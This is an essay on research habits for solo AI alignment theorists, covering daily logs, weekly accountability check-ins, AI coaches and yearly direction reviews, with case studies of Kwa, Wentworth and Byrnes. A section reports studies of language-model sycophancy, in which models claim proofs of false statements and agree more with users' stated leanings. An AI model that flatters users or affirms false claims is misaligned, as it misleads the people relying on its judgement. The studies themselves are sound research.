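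Some researchers benefit from an audience by publishing their logs. Tekofsky did this during six months of grant-funded alignment study, but worried about "audience capture", in which someone gradually changes to suit the people who reward them. Tekofsky's example was Nicholas Perry, a vegan whose videos of himself playing the violin drew little interest, but who found an audience by eating on camera and kept eating more. Tekofsky didn't expect anything so drastic from writing for LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, but thought new researchers might drift, without noticing, towards whatever readers approved of.

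Tekofsky's defence was to make three commitments in public before starting:

- show unfinished work and unflattering confusions
- explore new paths and document them, including the dead ends
- keep working towards an overall picture of alignment that explains how each piece of work would help

By Tekofsky's own rough guesses, aiming for new paths gave a 10% chance of finding a useful new one, compared with 1% for following established paths. But it also lowered the chance of ending up on any useful path, new or established, from 81% to 20%. Publishing mattered because the most likely result of aiming for new paths, at 60%, was a dead end that nobody had explored before, which would save other people time only if they could read about it.

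The series that followed, Tekofsky's *Research Journals*, is described as weekly notes but has only seven posts. The readers' vote scores show the kind of pressure Tekofsky had in mind. Readers gave the lowest score, 11, to rough notes on intelligence and the highest, 53, to a review of OpenAI's approach to alignment. A theorist who followed the votes would write less about their own confusion and more about famous laboratories, although the review may simply have been better.

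Publishing the rough notes drew technical criticism, which was more useful than votes and which a private notebook could not have drawn. In *Loose Threads on Intelligence* (2022), Tekofsky admitted that three weeks of work had produced no coherent answer, and that the post was unpolished to save time for research. A reader, Leon Lang, replied with a long list of technical objections. One was that Tekofsky had treated heading for a target state and moving in a target direction as much the same thing, though finding a whole path is a different computation from choosing the next step. Tekofsky thought the two differed only in time horizon, and they discussed it further.

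*There are many ways to keep a digital research journal* (2016) accepts that some people dislike working in public and that for some research it would be imprudent or unethical. It treats writing regularly as just as important as writing in public. Rylan Schaeffer, in *Rylan's Approach to Research*, asks collaborators to keep two documents: a daily journal organised however they like, and a set of slides presenting the key results to other people. A solo theorist could similarly keep the daily log private and publish a short account at the end of each line of inquiry. They could then admit confusion in the log without worrying about how it would look to a funder.

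### Asking a language model to read the log

*Logging Research* describes using GPT-4, a model much weaker than current ones, to summarise a week's random ideas, and calls the result vague. The summary sorted the ideas under five headings and praised the log for its "deep engagement with critical questions at the forefront of AI research", but it didn't identify which ideas conflicted or which one to try first.

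Current models would probably do better, but part of the problem was asking for a summary. A theorist will learn more from narrower requests, such as a list of every failed attempt with its date and stated reason, or of every next step that no later entry mentions. Such lists are easy to check against the log, but they require detailed entries. *Advice and Resources for New Machine Learning Researchers* recommends verbose journals partly because they give AI assistants context.

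Schulman found the missing pieces while rereading his entries himself, and a theorist who reads only a model's summary loses the chance to do the same. It therefore makes sense to do the weekly review first and then ask the model for anything the theorist missed.

### Chores and unread entries

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to fool machine learning systems, keeps a file where he adds an entry whenever he thinks of something that might make a good paper. He published several years of it in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024). He rereads the file only a few times a year. One entry stops mid-sentence, he no longer knows what some others meant, and he once wrote down an idea without noticing it was already there. Even so, nearly ten papers came out of the file.

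Rereading a list of ideas only rarely works well because Carlini can judge an idea more objectively by the time he returns to it, and anything he picks has seemed good to him twice. A daily log needs more frequent rereading, because a theorist who discovers a repeated mistake after six months has already spent the grant. A few extra words would have kept the unreadable entries clear, and entries in a daily log can become unreadable in the same way.

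A log can also become a chore. Ten minutes a day plus half an hour for a weekly review comes to about 35 hours over a six-month grant, or roughly one working week. That time is well spent if the log helps the theorist avoid months of related failures, but not if it only produces a neat archive. If nothing in the log has changed the theorist's plans for a month, they can shorten each entry to the result, the reason for any failure and the next step.

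On bad days even that may be too much. The UNC Writing Center's *Daily Work Logs*, written by a doctoral student, describes spending a couple of minutes on a few factual sentences, such as which article the student finished reading or how many words they added. If they made no progress, they write that down and move on. For a theorist, "Nothing worked today, still stuck on line 4" is a good enough entry.

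### The invented case: Tuesday's entry

By Monday evening, the theorist had checked 20 of the 36 cases, and the majority preferences formed a ranking in all of them. They had started with a 50% chance that a counterexample existed. If there was just one and it was equally likely to be anywhere in the table, that chance was now about 31%. Tuesday's entry reads:

- **Question:** is there a case among the 36 where the majority preferences don't form a ranking?
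- **Prediction (9:00):** 30% that one of the last 16 cases fails. I still expect to be looking for a general proof by Thursday.
- **Tried:** cases 21 to 36 by hand, then a program to check the whole table.
- **Result:** case 23 fails. With A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, the majority goes in a circle. Case 28 is the same with subagents 2 and 3 swapped. The other 34 are fine. The program found one copying mistake, in case 31, which I've corrected.
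- **Reason for failure:** a different pair of subagents wins each vote, so no subagent is on the winning side all three times. Larger odd groups can fail in the same way.
- **Kill criterion:** met at 10:20, at case 23.
- **Next step:** on Wednesday at 9:00, decide what to do about majority voting. Then put case 23 beside a case that differs in only one subagent's ranking and see what changes.
- **Time:** table, estimated 2 days, took 2 days. Program, estimated 20 minutes, took 50.
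- **Still open:** what happens with four options?

By Wednesday morning the circle looks so obvious that the theorist would have sworn they saw it coming, if the log didn't say 30%.

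## Check-ins with partners, mentors, paid monitors and language models

A solo theorist can stop keeping a log, or keep a perfect log of work on the wrong problem, without anyone noticing. A check-in brings in someone who might notice. Checking whether the theorist did the work is a separate job from judging whether the work was worth doing.

A friend who knows no mathematics can do the first job, but the second requires someone who understands the work. A solo theorist will probably need two people, just as researchers at MATS have both a research manager and a mentor.

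Theorists run into trouble when they have one kind of check-in and assume it shows both whether they are working and whether the work is worthwhile. A friend who hears every week that the theorist has met all their commitments can't tell that the commitments were pointless. An expert who reads a draft every three months could tell, but won't notice that the theorist did nothing for five weeks in between.

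### Half an hour a week

The first job fits into a weekly call of 30 minutes, with a little time left over for the second.

1. **Last week's commitments (3 minutes).** The theorist reads out the list exactly as they wrote it and marks each item done or not done. Working from memory makes it easy to replace a missed item with something else that went well.
2. **Evidence (7 minutes).** The theorist shows something for each finished item, such as a page of examples, a counterexample or a record of hours. A partner who can't follow the mathematics can still ask which parts are new this week.
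3. **Obstacle (8 minutes).** The theorist describes whatever cost the most time, using the reason recorded in the log. If the answer is "I got stuck", the partner asks on which line.
4. **Next commitments (5 minutes).** The theorist names one to three small milestones for the week. The partner writes them down, so that one copy exists which the theorist can't quietly edit.
5. **One question about the direction (7 minutes).** The partner might ask what the theorist will do next if this works, or what would make them stop.

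The partner doesn't need to be an expert to ask the last question, because they only need to notice whether the theorist has an answer. A theorist who can't say what they would do with the lemma has learned something, even if the partner doesn't know what a lemma is. If the partner knows the field, it makes sense to go through the first two steps quickly and spend most of the call on the last one.

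If the theorist misses the same commitment two weeks in a row, the partner shouldn't accept it a third time unchanged. The theorist can make it smaller, drop it, or admit that they don't want to do it and say why. Two theorists who check in with each other need this rule most, since each has an interest in the other being lenient.

This comes to 13 hours over a six-month grant. Daily check-ins would take far more time, and a day of theoretical work often produces nothing to show.

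### Kwa's year at MIRI

The fullest account of long but rare check-ins comes from a team rather than a solo theorist. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa describes working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, from September 2022 to September 2023. He started with two colleagues, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more joined later. Their mentor was Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director.

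The team began with the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point at which an AI's abilities generalise much further than its alignment does, then moved to idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. They usually examined a problem, decided it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandoned it after a few days to a few months. Kwa thinks they learned very little from these directions. Around March he realised that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, and he cut his time on it to a quarter.

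Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages more than three hours a week, far more than a short weekly meeting would have given them. Kwa still thought a short weekly meeting would have been better, because the format was bad for feedback. If the team took a wrong turn the day after Soares left, they could follow it for five weeks. Soares had told them that weekly meetings would be a greater burden on him, presumably because each one would interrupt his other work.

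Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas, one of which was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on them intermittently for a few months without much progress, then went back for advice and learned that Soares had never been excited about either. Soares remembers saying that he didn't see how such a project would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt there was something to learn. Solo theorists can easily mistake an expert's "sure, try it" for an endorsement. It is safer to ask whether the expert would spend a month of their own time on the idea.

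It was also hard to disagree with Soares. He became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and Kwa believes this taught the team to voice fewer objections. Barnett thought they often lost several months at a time to work that Soares didn't consider promising, and could have avoided this.

About a year into the project, shortly before the dialogue, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In that one conversation, he pointed out enough problems with the research, and with the case for its usefulness, that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left.

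Secrecy was part of the reason it came so late. Soares worried that his way of thinking could also speed up the development of more powerful AI, so the team needed his permission to share his ideas. Before sharing their own, they had to work out which parts came from him. Kwa came to think they were too cautious. Solo theorists rarely have such a good reason to wait, but many put off showing their work because it isn't finished.

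Others on the team were more positive about the year. Jeremy Gillen called it strongly positive and said Soares's help in the last few months was incredibly valuable, especially when he pointed out where the research was going wrong. Gillen also estimated that communication problems had slowed the project by about a factor of two. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction that he said wouldn't exist without Soares. So if the whole team had heard Shlegeris's criticisms in the second month and stopped, it would also have lost work that one member valued. Kwa says they would definitely not have expected to do better without Soares, because the point of the project was to learn his approach.

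Soares replied after skimming the start of the conversation and a few of the other contributions. He wrote that the mentorship was Hebbar's idea, and that he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled on intermittent attention, which he called a "sad/grudging shot". He thought this explained much of what otherwise looked like unforced errors. His account suggests that a theorist should find out how much time a mentor wants to give, and get the weekly questions from someone else.

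### Paying someone to ask

A theorist with no suitable friend can pay someone to check in. The Effective Altruism Forum post *my stack* describes several years of using Boss as a Service, a company that provides a human "boss" in India for a monthly fee. The boss asks the client to set goals and checks in every day by email or WhatsApp. The boss normally asks for proof too, but the writer chose to skip this. The writer signed up while between jobs, when they couldn't face even a few hours of applications a day, and kept the service after finding work.

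Later the writer replaced the boss with an ongoing ChatGPT conversation that follows a written guide to the same routine. ChatGPT answers at once and can read the writer's calendar. Every morning, the writer reports on the previous workday and sets goals for the new day. ChatGPT then adds up the hours worked so far that week and calculates whether the weekly target is still within reach.

About 95% of these goals are for time spent rather than achievements. This suits theory well, because a theorist can promise to spend four hours looking for a proof but can't promise to find one. A target in hours also gives the theorist no reason to call a shaky proof finished. The theorist can still meet the target on a day when every attempt fails, which matters because most attempts do.

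But a count of hours can't show whether the theorist spent them well. An hour rereading a familiar paper counts as much as an hour struggling with the definition that the whole project depends on, and rereading is more comfortable. Counting hours at a desk also misses ideas that come on a walk. *my stack* describes an attempt to add a short written reflection each night on how well the working time had gone, apparently because the count alone felt incomplete.

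The same record is more useful if the theorist splits the hours into categories. If the total stays at 30 a week while time on the main question falls from 20 to 8, even a partner with no training can see that the work has drifted. The theorist could also promise one artefact a week, which would show some of what the hours don't.

The writer also uses Beeminder, a website where users set numerical targets and pay the company if they fall behind. It led to the first exercise routine of the writer's adult life. The writer has paid thousands of dollars in penalties, although they report most of the figures themselves and could easily lie. They don't lie because after one false report they could never fully trust the tool again, and keeping it is worth more to them than avoiding a $30 penalty.

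That argument won't persuade everyone, and someone living on a grant may not be able to afford to test it. If a theorist does stake money, it should depend on working the hours or sending the weekly report, because a fine for not proving a lemma would punish them for picking a hard one.

### Trials of partners and AI coaches

The success rates that popular articles often quote for accountability to another person are best ignored, because they usually appear without details of who took part or what counted as success. The articles say that people have a 65% chance of reaching a goal if they promise someone they will, and a 95% chance if they also make regular appointments to report on it.

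The best recent evidence is about AI coaches. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and had everyone set three goals for the coming month. The first group just typed in their goals. The second answered written questions about their work and priorities before doing so. The third discussed much the same topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

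Two weeks later, the 323 people who had completed both sessions and passed the attention checks rated their own progress on a seven-point scale.

| How people set their goals | Average progress after two weeks |
|---|---|
| No help | 3.02 |
| Written questions | 3.34 |
| Conversation with the AI coach | 3.45 |

People who used the AI coach made more progress than those who got no help. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which puts a typical person in the coached group ahead of about 63% of those who got no help. The coach didn't do significantly better than the written questions. People who talked to it felt more accountable for their goals than people who wrote answers, and those who felt more accountable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is the main thing the conversation adds. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign how accountable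 people felt, and people who feel more accountable may differ in other ways.

A theorist may get most of the benefit from a written list of questions alone. In the trial, the coach was told to put participants' own priorities first, and 40% of the goals in its group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% in the group that got no help. A theorist who plans each week with an agreeable model could drift in the same way, so the research question should remain the main topic of the conversation.

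The trial did not include human partners for comparison. Schimpf and colleagues cite a 2023 review of randomised trials in which coaching improved performance, well-being and goal attainment by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, but this result may not apply to weekly calls with a friend who isn't a trained coach. In the mostly health-related experiments that Harkin and colleagues combined, reporting to someone was also associated with better results than telling no one.

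### Asking a model whether the argument works

Language models can also attempt the second job. A current model covers more mathematics than any friend and can read a draft at any hour. But models tend to agree with users or flatter them. This tendency, called sycophancy, is dangerous for someone who has no colleague to disagree with them.

In mathematics, researchers can measure this by asking models to prove false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such test, BrokenArXiv, run by the evaluation project MathArena. It uses statements from the abstracts of recent papers, altered to be false, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. In the May 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 72% and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 38%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview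 scored 16% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 5%.

Newer models have come out since, and the jump between two successive OpenAI models suggests that scores can rise quickly. Even so, asking a model to "prove this lemma" is a poor way to find out whether the lemma is true. Asking it to "prove or refute this" at least makes clear that both answers are acceptable.

Training a model to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem by itself. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model on matched pairs of true and false statements. Before training, it could not tell them apart at all. Afterwards, it called 79% of the false statements false, but also 51.5% of the true ones. Suppose a theorist thinks a lemma has a 20% chance of being false. If this model rejects it, the chance that it is false becomes

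(0.2 × 0.79) / (0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.515) ≈ 0.28

The rejection has raised the theorist's estimate only from 20% to 28%. A critic that objects to most things is nearly as uninformative as one that praises everything, and telling a model to "be harsh" may make it object to most things.

Comparing the model's verdicts on both members of a pair helped more. Cheng and colleagues found that the trained model gave different verdicts on the true and false versions 41% of the time, and in those cases it was right about 84% of the time. A theorist can copy this by submitting a lemma in one conversation and, in another, an altered version that can't be true if the lemma is. If the model finds a fatal flaw in both, its objections probably aren't much use.

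The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, with only yes or no allowed as answers. Each model was tested with both options, so any extra agreement came from the phrasing. When the question was the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?", the answer was yes 48% of the time. When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

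Models agreed more often when the user sounded unsure than when the user sounded confident. They said yes to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time, and to the same sentence ending in "right?" 41% of the time. With many recent models, the tentative wording still increases agreement but the confident wording doesn't. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?" This matters to theorists because a tentative question feels like the honest way to ask about your own work.

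The question "Should I go with Luna?" got a yes 71% of the time, so models often approved both names. "Should I continue with this definition?" may likewise get a yes whichever definition the theorist has in mind. But none of Parikh's questions had a right answer, and a model may defer to the user less on a proof than on a cat's name.

There is also evidence that flattery does less harm than people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI model. The model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average, and they became slightly more accurate on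 questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82% expected the opposite effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the model gave people enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. A second version that they told to be more sycophantic did less to move people away from their leanings. The result is encouraging, but these participants had held their opinions for only a few minutes, whereas a theorist may have held theirs for months and usually writes the only description of the idea that the model sees.

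A few habits follow for anyone who uses a model as a critic:

- Present the argument as a draft by someone unnamed, without saying whether you believe it.
- Ask for something you can check, such as the smallest counterexample or the first line that doesn't follow from the ones before.
- Put a deliberate mistake into a copy of the proof and submit that too. If the model misses it, its approval of the real version means little.

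These habits work for proofs because the theorist can verify the answer. It is much harder to check whether a research direction matters, so a model's answer to that question deserves less weight. Asking the model which published results already overlap with that direction is more useful, because the theorist can look them up.

### Finding a partner

The easiest way to approach an expert is to send them something short to read before the work begins. Hobbhahn recommends a two- or three-page plan covering what the project aims to do, how that would help, what the steps are, and how the project relates to existing research. A theorist could add the kill criteria, since a reader who has seen similar attempts fail may know better ones.

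A theorist who shares a plan too early gets back comments they could have written themselves, but if they wait too long, they may spend a month on something a reader could have told them wouldn't work. Hobbhahn advises asking people they have met at conferences, or who post on similar topics, whether they would look at the plan. Busy readers won't comment in detail, so the theorist should ask only whether the project is worthwhile and whether one person can do it. Even someone who has no time may suggest somebody else.

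For the weekly call, another solo theorist is often the best choice because each can help the other in the same way. Hobbhahn says people who want collaborators have to seek them out, since most people don't announce what they are working on. He suggests searching the forums for related posts, asking around, and using the alignment Slack workspace. A collaboration can be as little as a short call once a month.

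Hobbhahn thinks joining a programme is almost surely better than working alone if the interests match, and that applying is worth the effort even with poor odds. He says the MATS application questions were useful exercises in themselves. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* shows that MATS still included theory work in 2026. Altair's Dovetail project is another natural place to look for people who work on agent foundations, and Demski has also taken on mentees.

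Programmes open and close, and their mentors change with each intake. A theorist should check the next round's mentor list before applying, because a programme full of people who train models may offer good company but nobody who can judge a definition. Established researchers also sometimes help outside programmes, as Wentworth did with Duleba.

### The invented case: a circle with a name

The theorist studying subagents has a weekly call with a former classmate who now teaches economics. By the first Friday, the theorist has finished the table of 36 cases and ruled out majority voting. The new plan is to spend three weeks looking for a different voting rule that turns any set of rankings into a group ranking.

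The first idea is a points rule, in which each subagent gives two points to its favourite option, one to the next and none to the last. In the case where majority voting produced a cycle, all three options get three points. The theorist finds this tie unsatisfying, but better than a cycle.

When the theorist shows the table as evidence for the week, the partner recognises case 23 at once as a Condorcet cycle, which economists teach to undergraduates. The partner then asks what the theorist will do if no voting rule works, and mentions a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Suppose there are at least three options, and a finite group of two or more subagents who may rank them in any way. Then no rule can always produce a group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

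- If every subagent prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's preference between A and B depends only on how the subagents rank those two.
- There is no single subagent whose ranking the group always follows.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, so it must sometimes fail to produce a ranking, as it did in case 23. The points rule always produces a ranking, if ties are allowed, so it must break one of the conditions. The theorist finds out how in a few minutes. If two subagents rank A over B over C and the third ranks B over A over C, A beats B by five points to four. If the third subagent then moves C up to second place, A and B tie on four points each, even though no subagent has changed its preference between A and B.

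Without the theorem, the theorist would have spent the three weeks finding a separate fault in each new rule. A language model could have named the circle on Tuesday, but it hadn't occurred to the theorist that anyone might have named it. The partner writes down two commitments for the following Friday:

- Read a proof of Arrow's theorem, and write half a page on which of the three conditions a group of subagents could do without.
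- Search for known restrictions on the rankings that prevent circles, before trying to invent one.

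## Periodic reviews of a research direction

Daily logs and weekly check-ins leave little time to ask whether a question still matters. A direction review sets aside time for that.

### What each interval can decide

A week of theory work provides too little evidence for a big decision. If four proofs have failed since Monday, the week's plan may have been too ambitious, and a weekly review can correct that. A month usually contains several timeboxes, so the theorist can compare how they ended and decide whether a line of inquiry deserves another month. Judging the direction takes a quarter or a year, because the theorist needs to see how several lines of inquiry turned out and what other people have published in the meantime.

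Keeping to these limits helps a theorist avoid abandoning a direction because of one bad week. Someone who decides that the direction is hopeless can write down the reason and reread it at the next quarterly review. If it still looks right after two months, it deserves serious consideration. Discoveries are an exception. A counterexample that meets a kill criterion ends a line of inquiry the day it is found, and a theorist who learns that someone else has solved the problem shouldn't wait for the next review either.

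### Nanda's weekly questions

Neel Nanda recommends checking your priorities at least once a day, and more thoroughly once a week. The table summarizes his weekly questions and lists places where a solo theorist might find the answers.

| Nanda's question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What is my goal right now? | The written sub-goal, next to the questions in the week's log entries |
| What progress have I made towards it? | New examples, counterexamples and definitions |
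| What has taken the most time? | The hours in the log, by type of work |
| What has blocked me? | The reasons for failure, copied into one list |
| What mistakes have I made, and how can I change my approach so that they don't happen again? | Wrong predictions and bad time estimates |
| What am I confused about? | Terms that changed meaning during the week |
| Am I missing something? | The check-in partner, or a search for overlapping results |

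The answer to the question about mistakes should be a change of method, not a resolution to try harder. For example, a theorist who spent three days trying to prove a false lemma might decide to spend an hour checking small cases before starting any proof. Nanda also warns against feeling guilty about wasted time, since everyone wastes some.

He thinks people could often easily come up with something better to do, but that nothing normally prompts them to try. This is probably as true of theory as of the interpretability research he supervises. But theorists will more often have to answer "none" to the question about progress, and a single week of that answer shouldn't worry them much.

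### Five questions for a longer review

In a quarterly or yearly review, the order of the questions matters.

1. **Does the problem still matter?** The theorist names who would use an answer and what for. If nobody would, the other questions can wait.
2. **Has the route become more or less credible?** It helps to write down a probability before opening the last review, because otherwise the old number will influence the new one.
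3. **What did I predict last time, and what happened?** Now the theorist opens the last review. If most of its predictions failed but the route seems more credible than before, one of the two needs explaining.
4. **Has the world changed?** AI progress, other people's results and funding all count. A model that proves lemmas overnight makes some routes cheaper, but fast progress also leaves less time for a slow theory to be useful.
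5. **Would I start this today?** This question leaves out sunk costs, and it comes last so that the theorist answers it with the evidence in view.

A researcher can take the last question too literally. Suppose the current direction needs three more months and an equally valuable new one would need six. The months already spent are no reason to continue, but the knowledge gained in them makes the current direction quicker to finish. The fair comparison is between the work each would take from now on.

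The review can end in one of five decisions:

- continue, with new predictions for the next review
- narrow the question
- shelve it
- hand it over to someone better placed to work on it
- stop

Continuing a research direction is the easiest choice because it seems to require nothing. If the theorist must write new predictions before continuing, that choice takes a little effort, and the predictions can be checked at the next review.

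### Wentworth's plan, 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth published a post about his research direction every year from 2021 to 2025. A commenter on *The Plan* (2022) wrote that yearly reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they felt optimistic about had been sorely lacking.

The first post, Wentworth's *The Plan* from 2021, proposed to sort out the field's basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave this a better than even chance of working in time. Most of his research has been on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will tend to form the same concepts if they learn from the same world. His 2025 update uses a box of gas as an example. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas's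 behavior from the same few quantities, such as its energy and volume.

| Year | Main work | Expectations and results |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The mathematics of abstraction | Hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions by mid-2022, and expected the field to agree on a paradigm in about five years |
| 2022 | The same, with less time for it than planned | Theory went faster than expected and applications slightly slower. The algorithms didn't arrive |
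| 2023 | Natural latents | These largely solved the theory's main problem, which was that it couldn't handle approximation |
| 2024 | An image editor to test the theory, then smaller theoretical projects | The editor took three to four months and didn't work very well |
| 2025 | A search for the "next foothold" | Exploratory, with no date attached |

A natural latent is, roughly, information that you can recover from many separate parts of a system and that explains what those parts have in common. The gas's energy is an example, because you can work it out at many moments or estimate it from many small regions. The image editor would have let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, to see whether those latents matched human concepts. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from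 its failure.

Wentworth's focus on abstraction never changed, and *The Plan* (2023) explains why. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that would block many different plans, rather than trying to make one particular plan succeed. For example, someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could have worked on building prototypes quickly and measuring what happened inside them, which would have helped whichever design succeeded. So he reported that his daily work stayed the same when he widened his target in 2022 from human values to whatever goals an AI could most naturally represent.

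The reviews are unusually frank about what went wrong. In 2022 Wentworth admitted that he had accepted nearly every conference and workshop invitation in the first half of the year. He then started declining most of them. He also noted that if theory ran ahead of practice, the theory might be losing touch with reality. Because he had written this in a post, a reader could quote it to him two years later and ask how the practical side had gone. He answered that it had been about as hard as he expected.

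The effect of a failed prediction is harder to see. In 2021 Wentworth described the shift to a shared paradigm within about five years as a "crucial load-bearing part" of his reasoning. By the end of 2022 he thought one was forming. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on it, put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, and planned to do more of the work himself. He kept his research direction, which was consistent with his 2021 post, where he wrote that he expected to have a workable paradigm of his own whether or not anyone else adopted it. Continuing may well have been right, but the posts don't show what result would have led him to stop.

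One commenter on the 2025 update argued that Wentworth didn't seem to be making much progress relative to how close he believed he was, citing Wentworth's 2024 estimate that he and Lorell needed to become three to four times as productive to feel on track. The commenter also thought they had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon warned against, and should have studied particular words and concepts in detail first. The commenter hadn't followed the work closely since summer 2024 and asked for any concrete evidence that it would help.

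A second commenter agreed, and estimated that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth had. The first commenter strongly disagreed with this estimate if it was meant as a judgement of Wentworth's quality, and ranked him third among thinkers about the philosophy of alignment. The discussion then moved to whether a small edit could redirect a mind's goals. None of the replies showed that the research was on schedule, and nobody in the thread answered a question about how Wentworth's AI forecasts had changed since 2024.

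### Byrnes's change of course

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, works on how to align an AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he reported great progress on his main project, working out how human social instincts operate in the brain. He then put it on hold to reconsider the bigger picture of AI safety, and planned to return to neuroscience only after thinking hard about what he hoped to get from it.

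Byrnes reviewed his research direction after a good year, though a theorist is more likely to do this when the work is going badly. Both of his reviews open with a saying attributed to the preacher D. L. Moody, that we should fear failure less than success at something that doesn't matter.

The change made his work much less pleasant. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he compares 2024 to zipping down a street and 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He gives three reasons why neuroscience is easier for him:

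- it has plenty of experimental evidence already
- its questions certainly have answers
- the things he doesn't understand are surrounded by things he does

Alignment theory has none of these advantages yet, so someone who judged the two projects by how productive they felt would have gone back to neuroscience by spring.

To keep his spirits up, Byrnes kept a list of things he knew in 2025 that he hadn't known in 2024. The list grew long, but by the end of the year his best ideas for a solution were two broad ones, both with severe problems. Keeping such a list is a good habit for a theorist who has no theorems to count, although almost anyone who reads for a year could fill one. The list would be better evidence of progress if each entry also named a decision it had changed.

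Byrnes also made some smaller decisions in his 2025 review. He set aside for now a project about worlds with several competing AIs, partly because he had come to expect a single dominant one. He published part of his neuroscience to-do list so that someone else could take up what he had dropped. This is an easy way to hand work over, though it's possible that no one will take it up.

He doesn't go through the previous year's plans one by one. In 2024 he said he would probably turn some of his posts into a paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring, but the 2025 review doesn't mention it. A plan like that is easy to forget, so it helps to open the old review and check each item.

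### What would have ended either direction

Neither series includes a clear condition for abandoning the direction. Wentworth came closest in 2021, when he wrote that he would shift strategy a lot if he expected advanced AI within about 18 to 24 months, roughly the time he thought he would need to put something together from whatever he understood by then. His example was to spend a few more months on algorithms and then apply them to interpretability, which would have changed how he used the theory more than whether he believed it.

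The condition also doesn't specify whose forecast counts. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), recorded in June, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted superintelligence in roughly two to three years. As of December 2026, that leaves about 19 to 31 months, which overlaps with Wentworth's range. Wentworth might reasonably use his own forecast instead. In the 2025 update, he planned to stay focused on foundations until "very late in the game", which he didn't quantify.

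Byrnes wants to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AI or prove that it has no solution. An impossibility proof would end the direction, but it would first require a precise statement of the problem, and he sets no date. He also relies on a forecast that language models will stop improving before they meet his definition of general intelligence. In 2024 he conceded that they hadn't plateaued yet and joked that it would happen "any day now". He repeated the joke in 2025, in a passage he said was mostly copied from the year before. Models have kept improving since. If he had attached a date and a test to the forecast, he would at least have had to revise the passage rather than copy most of it.

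Each year, Byrnes invites readers to argue that he should spend his time differently. This brings in outside judgement, but leaves readers to work out what would persuade him.

Both researchers could defend having no stopping rule, since a broad direction can survive many failures and neither was working on a six-month grant. A theorist on such a grant should probably set a tripwire, meaning a result that would prompt them to reconsider, instead of a kill criterion, because a rule for abandoning a whole direction is hard to write well. For natural abstraction, a tripwire might come from an experiment Wentworth describes, which involves training networks with different designs on different data and looking for shared concepts. A theorist could agree in advance to reconsider whether minds converge at all if the networks shared very few. Wentworth might fairly object that the researchers had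 looked in the wrong place inside the networks, but the objection would be more convincing if he made it before the experiment.

### Doubting assumptions early and often

Benson-Tilsen thinks people often work for years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they work on, and are then too settled to change. He advises investigating key questions "early and often", because a wrong assumption rules out a whole range of possible research for as long as they hold it. He tells beginners to assume they already defer to others on many important points, to find out where, and then to gradually start checking those points for themselves.

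Doubts about a research direction are more useful when they have consequences for the work. For example, a theorist who assumes that an agent's goals stay fixed could list which of their results would survive if the goals changed. Asking "but what even is alignment?" is not enough. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the question is important, but thinks people often ask it because it questions the assumption that is easiest to challenge, and that it lets them avoid hearing what someone else has learned.

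Failures are a good source of doubts like this. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a theorist studies a chess-playing AI and eventually decides that it is too simple to be relevant. The narrow lesson is to stop studying chess programs. A bolder lesson is that systems so unlike minds won't teach you much of what you need to know about minds, which would also rule out many other toy models. The bolder lesson is more likely to be wrong, so it needs testing. Benson-Tilsen suggests asking "How could I have thought that faster?" and also asking what you will probably wish you had realised sooner.

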